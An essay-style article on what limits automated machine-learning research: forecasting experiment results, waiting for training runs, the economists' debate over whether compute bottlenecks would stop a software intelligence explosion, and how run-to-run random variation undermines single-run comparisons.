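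In one test, the team trained 72 runs of a small language model, half of them with a change that stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. This was after the first fifth of the run, so the early curves did not show the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both identified the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead at that point was right in 46 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change under different learning rates, schedules and seeds, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

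Forecasters were poor at spotting runs that would fail. Shortly before a failure (2 per cent of the planned run length), the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. At a rate of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, language models caught 36 per cent of the failures and a standard statistical method caught 41 per cent. Runs that individual users had shared online were also hard to forecast. Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on them, and much of the drop is explained by their logs having far fewer measurements.

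### Forecasting what a program will print

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 logged programs from 17 Kaggle contests. The model reads a program and a summary of the data, then forecasts the error messages, training logs and validation score that the program will print. On 1,700 new programs for the same contests, another language model judged that the forecast matched the real output in 77.9 per cent of cases. The best larger model without this training reached 41.1 per cent. The small model also used 13 to 1,061 times less processor time per forecast than the larger ones.

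Much of this accuracy concerns accidental difficulties in Brooks's sense. More than half of the training programs crashed, and the model predicted every syntax error, because a syntax error is visible in the code. Those forecasts would be unnecessary if the code were perfect. Predicting the validation score is closer to the essential difficulty. The model's prediction was within 5 per cent of the score for 78.1 per cent of programs, compared with 55.6 per cent for copying the score of the most similar logged program. A 5 per cent margin is also too wide to distinguish the bird network's results of 81.0 and 82.2.

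An agent that ran a program only when the model was unsure or forecast a new best score spent 30 to 40 per cent less time running programs, with about the same results. Ko and colleagues found that the model was weakest on programs that exceed the time limit, where a wrong forecast also wastes the most time. On three contests that were not in its training data, the share of its forecasts that matched the real results fell to 53.3 per cent.

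### When the ideas move away from the records

Forecasting is hardest when an idea is unlike anything in the records. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose better changes to language models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every proposal. In the paper's example, testing 25,600 proposals at 45 chip-hours each would cost over $16 million, so GPT-6 Sol forecast the gains instead, with 100 measured experiments in its prompt.

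Records also improved proposals directly. With 300 records in the prompt, the untrained Qwen's proposals for ordinary language models went from harmful to helpful on average, and the share of harmful proposals fell from 70 to 41 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's average gain stayed about the same, but its share of harmful proposals fell from 53 to 30 per cent.

Using the records for forecasts worked better, as long as Lin and colleagues kept them up to date. Three times during training, they ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its prompt. After 200 real runs in all, the trained Qwen's proposals gained more than twice as much on average as GPT-6 Sol's own. When the team left the first 100 records unchanged, the forecaster's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell during training from 72 per cent to 37 per cent, which is worse than chance. The forecaster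 with fresh results was right 61 per cent of the time at the end of training.

This happened because training rewards ideas that the forecaster overrates. The forecaster with the original records predicted a large gain from an optimizer change to Nanochat that was actually harmful, and the share of Qwen's Nanochat proposals built on that change rose from 30 to 79 per cent. After the first real runs, the share fell to 8 per cent. The square-root rule assumes that R² stays constant as a researcher considers more ideas, but in this experiment the forecasts got worse as the ideas changed.

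### What no forecaster can know

Models can now forecast many errors that are visible in the code, the rest of a smooth loss curve, and how changes to a recipe will rank when hundreds of experiments on that recipe have been logged. They do much worse on reward curves, failures, running times and ideas unlike any in the records. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Jaffe and Sherburn asked human researchers to forecast the same results, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

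A measured change is the idea's real effect plus the luck of that run, which neither people nor AI systems can forecast. If luck made up a fifth of the variance in the Kaggle contests, no forecaster could exceed an R² of 0.8, and Opus 5.5's 0.49 would be about 60 per cent of that maximum.

A forecast can replace a run without reaching the noise floor, because a single run is also noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, using one run to forecast a repeat of the same experiment gives an error √2 times the floor. On TasteVal's scale that is about 0.30, compared with roughly 0.41 for today's models. A forecast with an error of 0.30 would be about as informative as running the experiment once. When two ideas differ by less than the noise, neither that forecast nor a single run can reliably show which is better.

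## Waiting for training runs to finish

When nobody can predict which of two ideas is better, the researcher has to train both networks and wait. Programmers once had to wait for their computers too, and Brooks called that delay an accidental difficulty, which time-sharing had already reduced. If waiting for training runs is also accidental, it will shrink as tools improve.

### Brooks on slow turnaround

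Time-sharing helped programmers because it responded quickly, but Brooks pointed out that reducing response time below about 100 milliseconds brings no further benefit, because people don't notice shorter delays. He also expected little further gain from faster workstations. Thinking already seemed to be the main activity of a programmer's day in 1986, and he thought it would remain so even with a machine ten times as fast. Faster machines cannot shorten a task much if thinking takes up most of the time.

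The sum also applies to machine learning research, but there the machine's steps are often the long ones, and they do a different job. A compiler translates a program whose behaviour the programmer has already decided, so she loses nothing if it takes a second instead of an hour. A training run is a measurement, and nobody knew that the bird network would score 81.0 per cent without mirroring and 82.2 with it until the program had adjusted the parameters many thousands of times. If the researcher halves the number of adjustments, she gets her answer sooner, but it describes a half-trained network.

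Some of the wait is still accidental. If the chip sits idle while the program reads photographs from a disk, better code shortens the run without changing the model's score. A faster chip also shortens a given run, but researchers often use the extra speed to train a larger model and wait as long as before.

### Ten rounds of experiments

Suppose the researcher moves on to a larger network and improves it in ten rounds, each based on what she learned in the last. Preparing a round takes two days and training takes five, so the project takes 10 × (2 + 5) = 70 days. If an agent prepares every round instantly, the project takes 50 days. This is 1.4 times as fast, which matches the formula 1/(1 − a) when the accidental share a is 2/7.

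Adding chips shortens a machine learning project only to a limited extent, because much of the work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. The updates within a training run are serial because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Researchers can shorten a run by dividing the arithmetic of each update among several chips, but beyond some number the chips spend more time exchanging results than computing. Rounds of experiments are also serial when each round depends on the results of the last. Suppose a project needs ten such rounds, and each round trains one model for five days. With ten times as many chips, a researcher could train ten variants in each round, but the project would still take 50 days.

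Running more variants in each round helps somewhat. If the ideas are independent and their gains follow a normal distribution, going from ten variants a round to a hundred brings about 1.6 times as much progress per round. If the project is only a search among similar ideas, six or seven large rounds could therefore achieve as much as ten small ones. This doesn't work if researchers need the results of round three to think of the question they will test in round four.

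She could also run the follow-up experiments before she knows which she needs. Suppose a round can come out in three ways, and she knows what she would try next in each case. She can then train the current network and all three possible successors at once, which takes four runs instead of two and saves five days. Combining three rounds takes 13 runs instead of three, and combining four takes 40 instead of four. The number of runs roughly triples with each round she saves, and she has to foresee every result that would change her plans.

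Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object to a standard economic model of research because it puts no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. In the model, a sudden, very large increase in researchers produces almost unlimited progress almost at once. In practice, they point out, even an infinite number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries may have to come in sequence. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats limited chips and long training times as separate obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run side by side, and training each new generation of models could take months. Buying more chips mainly helps with the first obstacle.

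### Ways to shorten the wait

The most common remedy is to run smaller experiments. If the researcher tests each idea with a tenth of the compute, and each run takes half a day instead of five days, her ten rounds take 25 days. A full-size run at the end to confirm the result brings the total to 30. Preparation takes 20 of those days, so an agent that prepared everything instantly would cut the project to 10 days. That is a threefold speedup instead of 1.4, so fast coding helps much more when researchers can learn from small runs.

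*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers at AI companies. They said that small experiments are already standard practice and that the time needed to write the code usually limits how many they run. One warned that some methods work only at large scale. The examples were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. That training method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

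If a bad idea looks good in a small test, the researcher finds out when it fails at full size, but if a good idea looks bad, she drops it and never learns of the mistake. The remedy suggested in the interviews was to choose the smallest size that still gives most of the information, but for a new idea she can only guess that size.

Early stopping means ending a run when its early results look unpromising. Suppose a researcher trains five variants for one day each and continues only the leader for the remaining four. She uses nine days of chip time instead of 25, but the round still lasts five days. Early stopping mainly saves parallel compute. To save calendar time, she would have to plan the next round from the first day's results, and ten rounds would then take 30 days. But she would be planning without having seen how the variants perform later in training. Forecasts from early results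 work well in pre-training but are much less reliable in reinforcement learning.

Speeding up the training code loses the least information, because the program does the same arithmetic in less time. The possible speedup depends on how well engineers have already tuned the code. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. This is a useful saving on a run that costs millions of dollars, but it would shorten the researcher's five days by only 72 minutes. Larger speedups may slightly change the experiment's results. One interviewee thought that mixed-precision training, which stores some numbers with fewer digits, could double the speed of experiments, but rounding can make a run unstable, and the researcher would then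 have to check whether the idea or the rounding caused the problem.

### Whether more thinking can replace compute

Choosing the right size of test, or noticing that an experiment is unnecessary, takes thought and saves processor time. So thinking can replace some compute, and the dispute is about how much. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. The one in this debate is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

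Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems put into research. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and the exponent ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. We can choose units so that K, L and Y all equal 1 today.

If ρ is 1, the two inputs add up, and enough thinking can replace all the compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Each further unit of thinking adds less than the one before, but more thinking can still raise output without limit. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and output has an upper limit however much thinking is added. Papers often give the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes, below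 1 for complements, and 1 for Cobb-Douglas.

If K stays at 1 while L grows and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because it equals 1 divided by a growing number. Only the compute term remains, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Unlimited thinking, however clever, would therefore make progress at most 5.7 times as fast on the same chips.

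| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | no limit |

The table shows the pace of progress relative to today, with compute fixed and equal weights. The four values of ρ give similar results with ten times the research labour, so we would learn little from a modest increase about which value is right.

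If AI systems do the thinking, it needs chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for their experiments, and leaves open how a company should divide its chips between the two. In the production function, moving chips from experiments to AI researchers raises research labor (L) and lowers experiment compute (K). If the two are complements, the move eventually slows the company down.

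### The exchange between Epoch AI and Davidson

Interest in ρ comes from the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the improved systems do so faster, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, doubts this is likely. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research needs experimental data as well as ideas, and that a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to run enough experiments.

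Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is 0.7. At that value, Epoch AI claims, an explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient. It adds that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each at about three to four times a year. Software libraries and coding assistants have also automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding up progress.

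These supporting observations are weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own evidence. The matching growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but the research staff was also growing quickly in the same years. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's headcount grew at a rate of about 2.3 times a year, compared with 3.7 times for its spending on compute. Nobody can tell from such figures how much a company would have achieved with the extra people alone.

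Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He rounded the factory estimate to ρ = −0.4, which gives the limit of roughly six times. He had heard that economists' other estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, and he puts the corresponding limits at about 2 to 100. He gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI research. Most of the estimates measure effects within a year or so, and those over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise in days. The ratio of labour to capital in the factory data also varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labour by many factors of ten. The data also count workers without measuring how clever or quick they are. Davidson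 cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median guess was six times.

Davidson objects most strongly to the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these don't need less compute over time because the largest runs keep growing. Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving.

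After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the code, he also thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute would probably not stop an explosion early but might well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion, defined as an increase of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

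The critique of the factory numbers is convincing, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. The replacement value is much less secure. It comes from judgments about how fast research could go, which is what the parameter was supposed to predict. The choice between −0.2 and 0 also matters more than Davidson says. Davidson says it makes little difference while cognitive labour grows by up to a thousand times, but in the table above a thousandfold increase gives a pace of 10.4 at −0.2 and 31.6 at 0.

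### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the companies' choices. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a company's compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They collected headcounts, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

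They first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This would make the two inputs strong substitutes, so fixed compute would put no upper limit on progress. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They define this number as the company's research compute divided by the compute its training runs use, times a constant for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, so they read the result as zero, meaning that extra labour produces no progress without more near-frontier experiments.

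The two answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but experiments did not. The companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a substitute for labor. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies were therefore spending a growing share on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which suggests they could not do without them.

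Whitfill and Wu warn that the data are poor, and one gap particularly affects the experiments version. Their only figure for research compute came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put it at one third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. The same training compute series then appears on both sides of the equation they fit, as research compute and as a control, which pushes the estimated elasticity towards zero and makes the fit look tight.

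The compute version is fragile too. When they used only the years from 2020, σ fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to tell whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. When they adjusted the price of compute to account for algorithms that use chips more efficiently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 means the inputs are complements. With equal weights, the corresponding ρ of about −0.12 would put the limit above 300 times today's pace, well inside Davidson's range.

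People who build forecasts have to assume how well research labour can substitute for compute. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts the two inputs on the borderline between substitutes and complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one of several inputs that could become a bottleneck.

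### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The production function describes one moment. It gives the pace of progress for today's inputs, but an explosion depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next. For that, economists use an equation for growth, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

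A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort, and the constant θ sets the scale. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly as software improves, and a larger λ means extra effort at any one time brings more progress. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1.

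Epoch AI warns that this overstates the case for an explosion if progress also needs experiments. Ho and Whitfill work out the correction for a Cobb-Douglas mix of compute and labour. If compute stays fixed, only the labour part of E grows, so λ/β has to be multiplied by labour's share. From AI companies' spending, they estimate that compute's share is about two-thirds and labour's is one third, so λ/β has to exceed about 3 for an explosion. Their growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022 give a ratio of about 0.96, which the correction reduces to about 0.32. Their other estimates, based on counts of published papers, are also below 1 after the correction.

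That correction assumes that better algorithms do not make experiments more efficient. If they reduce the compute needed for each experiment in the same proportion as the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow with A, the correction disappears, and progress accelerates again whenever λ/β is above 1. This is Davidson's argument about efficient experiments in mathematical form. The equation can also express the sceptic's reply. If a useful experiment must always use, say, 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, then a more efficient algorithm improves the large run and the small one equally, and a company can still run only as many experiments as before.

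The dispute is over how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust it. Some direct evidence comes from the tests of new Transformer modifications at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, which suggest that researchers can use smaller runs to identify helpful changes but will rank them badly. Extrapolating a loss curve also becomes less precise the further it is extended. These results favour neither extreme, and they come from models far smaller than the largest in use.

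Estimates of λ/β vary as well. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change by computer. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests and estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimates were above 1, but each is based on a single growth rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the estimates for AI come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they mix the effects of research effort and more chips.

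To separate the two, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. TasteVal instead gives every AI model and human expert the same chip and compares what they achieve with it.

### Five researchers' estimates of the speed-up

In interviews published by Forethought, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a hypothetical scenario in March 2024. In it, 30 AI copies replace each employee at a company. The copies have the same skills as the employee and work 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough additional compute to run the copies.

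| Researcher | Normal progress and how long it would take in the scenario | Speed-up | Experiments if none had bugs | Experiments if run at smaller scale wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | a larger gain than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
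| 4 | 10 years in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times | 5% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

None of the five expected a speed-up close to 900 times. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle, and one said that jobs were already queuing for chips. If we put 900 times the labour into the production function with equal weights, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a twentyfold one to about −0.07. This conversion is rough because the scenario lets compute grow, but the five answers still cover nearly the whole range of ρ that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about.

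The estimates for experiments without bugs best indicate how much perfect code would help, and they range from 5 per cent to fivefold. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of "bug". One interviewee included cases where a researcher realises only after running an experiment that the question was misguided. Perfect code would not prevent that, so the larger figures probably include some essential difficulty. The interviewees also noted that large runs lose little time to coding errors, because teams usually find the errors in smaller trials first.

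They disagreed about whether the advantage would last. Researcher 4 thought that three years of progress would take about four months, a tenfold speed-up, but that ten years of progress would take three or four years. One would expect this if the improvements that need few experiments are used up first. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over ten years than over three. Another interviewee thought a new approach as important as the Transformer would probably appear within three to ten years and reward exploratory work. The interviewees also named work that needs little compute, such as better prompts, software built around a finished model, and fine-tuning, which one of them considered limited more by talent than by chips.

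The interviewers recruited only five people, all through professional contacts, and thought the group mainly represented researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also guessing about a hypothetical company. But some of their reasons can be checked against other evidence. One researcher doubted that better experiment design would help much, because many people already choose their experiments well and noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose.

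## Random variation between repeated runs

Suppose the researcher with the bird photographs trains the unmirrored network a second time, changes only the seed, and gets 80.4 per cent instead of 81.0. The score has moved by half of the 1.2 points that she was about to credit to mirroring. If she trains each version only once, the difference between their scores combines the effect of mirroring with the random variation in both runs. Perfect code would not remove this variation, which also sets a minimum on every forecaster's error.

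### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the starting values of the parameters (also called weights), the order of the photographs and the random mirroring, all of which the seed fixes. Another random division of the 10,000 photographs would also have produced different training and test sets. If she repeats the hyperparameter search, she may choose different values. Even two runs with the same seed can give different results, because a chip may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently.

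The last source of variation is the limited size of the test set. If a network names 82 per cent of all birds correctly, its score on 1,000 random photographs has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.2 points. A gain of twelve photographs, also 1.2 points, is no larger than this. Comparing two networks on the same photographs is somewhat more precise, because only the photographs that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are 100 of these, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of √100, or ten photographs, so chance could plausibly produce a gain of twelve.

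Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of variation on five tasks, including image classification and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They changed one random choice 200 times while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples. The results of 20 independent hyperparameter searches, each with up to 200 trials, varied on average about as much as results from different starting weights. Researchers at the time mostly varied only the starting weights, so they measured a small part of the noise.

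The team also repeated runs with every seed fixed, but could not make their image segmentation task, which labels each pixel of a picture, perfectly reproducible. Results also changed with the chip model and the version of the PyTorch library.

### Early evidence that researchers were misreading noise

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated robot to run using the same algorithm and hyperparameters with ten different random seeds. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported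 only their best runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that no paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used more than five seeds, their own included.

Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often such comparisons go wrong. Published improvements on their tasks averaged about two standard deviations of the noise. They simulated a researcher who accepts a new method only if it wins by at least that much. With one run of each method, she accepts about 10 per cent of the useless changes and misses about 75 per cent of the real improvements. With 50 runs of each and the same threshold, she accepts fewer than 5 per cent of the useless changes but misses about 90 per cent of the real improvements. Many real improvements are smaller than two standard deviations, and averaging 50 runs leaves too little noise to push most of them over the threshold.

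"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends running both methods under the same random choices and counting how often the new one wins. The new method passes if the plausible range for its win rate lies above 50 per cent and extends to at least 75 per cent. In simulations, this rule accepted about 5 per cent of changes that made no improvement and missed about 30 per cent of real improvements. It requires 29 runs of each method.

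### How much language models vary

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model of 300 million parameters five times with different starting weights and data orders, and the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. If the two sources were independent, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105 rather than 0.0082. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but earlier work also found that a small disturbance early in training, whatever its source, causes most of the variation.

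Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that chance could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models of about 1.3 billion parameters, the size at which university groups usually compare designs. A reported gain of 2 points may therefore be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing set of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible, since models can be alike in most respects and still differ in accuracy by more than the 2 points that separate rival designs.

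*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) illustrates how much the variation between seeds depends on the measure. It tested whether a model learns better if it first trains on artificial bracket puzzles. Over three seeds, the ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks, and the puzzles added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a separate grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported that the puzzles harm grammar or that they help it.

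Fine-tuning can be even noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found that accuracy did not improve. They spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already recorded. One of these concerned training on the best-structured quarter of the examples, which had scored 69.5 against 69.0 for a random quarter.

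Other properties of the same three models varied little. All of them reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) similarly found large variance on many standard language tasks and very little on a few. It also tested the folk belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found no seed that did better across tasks.

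A finished model's scores can vary too, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The smallest test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about 3 points. The 15-point figure is probably the range from worst to best, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot be much above 9 points. Taking the most likely word every time removes nearly all of this variation. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) used this method and found standard deviations below 0.5 points over three runs, but warns that the choice of questions matters more and that repeating the same questions cannot measure its effect.

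### How many runs a gain needs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true gain. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of s√(2/n). By convention, a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 times that size. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, which gives

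d = 2.8 × s√(2/n), or n ≈ 16(s/d)².

If one run takes 40 hours on an H100, a comparison costs this much:

| True gain | Runs of each version | Runs in total | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 4 | 8 | 320 |
| s | 16 | 32 | 1,280 |
| s/2 | 63 | 126 | 5,040 |
| s/4 | 252 | 504 | 20,160 |

Confirming a gain half as large costs four times as much. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, confirming a gain as large as the noise costs $3,200, and confirming a gain half that size costs $12,600. The runs can happen in parallel, unlike experiments that build on each other, so a researcher with 32 chips can confirm the larger gain in 40 hours. The smallest figures in the table are slightly too low because the researcher also has to estimate s from the same few runs.

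A standard deviation estimated from a few runs can be very inaccurate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, their formula gave about 11 runs per version for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. Because the number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, the true requirement could be anything from about a quarter of these figures to 40 times as much. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) did the same calculation for speech recognition. A single run was enough for one measure of how unevenly a system treats speakers' ethnic groups, but a measure of differences between accents needed 94, which the paper treats as more than anyone will train.

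Pre-training studies often run each configuration only once. *SPICE* (2026), which trains language models across many processors that exchange only part of their parameters, used a single seed for every configuration and spent the compute on tuning hyperparameters instead. It cites other recent studies that did the same. To estimate the noise, it cites a related experiment in which models of 134 million parameters, trained with four seeds, had a standard deviation in loss of at most 0.011. Using one seed is reasonable when poor hyperparameters would affect the results more than an unlucky seed, but readers then cannot tell whether a difference of 0.01 in loss is more than noise. At the largest scale, a company that occupies a large cluster for months to train one model does not repeat the run to measure this variation.

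### One run each for many ideas

If a researcher tries ten changes that have no effect and trains each one once, the best-scoring one will on average look 1.54 run-to-run standard deviations better than the baseline. With a hundred such changes, it will on average look 2.51 standard deviations better, which is more than the average published improvement on the tasks Bouthillier and colleagues studied.

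A useful change can easily be missed when many changes are tested with one run each. If one change in ten truly improves the score by s, the standard deviation between seeds, and the others do nothing, it ranks first about 34 per cent of the time. If it is one in a hundred, it ranks first about 8 per cent of the time. A researcher could repeat the ten best of the hundred with new seeds, but the useful one would be among them only about 40 per cent of the time.

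Trying more ideas still helps if their true effects differ. Let t be the standard deviation of the true effects and s that of the noise. On average, a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's measured lead over the other ideas is real. That fraction is half when true effects vary as much as the noise does, and a tenth when they vary a third as much. An agent that writes code in minutes increases the number of ideas tried but doesn't change t or s. The winner is therefore better on average, but its measured score also overstates its true effect by more.

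Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much automated searches inflate scores. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics. In every round a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used in the search. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the unseen questions. With 256 questions the excess was 1 to 5 points. No training took place, so this noise came from the questions alone.

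Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half. Over whole searches, none of these rules reliably beat keeping whichever version scored better. A strict rule blocks false gains, but it also blocks some real ones and leaves fewer questions for choosing.

### Experts and models on repeated seeds

Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts of TasteVal attempts, each with a budget of 40 hours on the chip. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. In a separate test, when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code instead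 of using a separate coding agent, it started about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to keep changes that had raised the validation score by luck.

This evidence comes from selected transcripts, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred or measure of how much harm it did. The TasteVal tasks are also deliberately designed to have little scoring noise, so skipping repeat runs probably hurts an agent less on them than it would in reinforcement learning.

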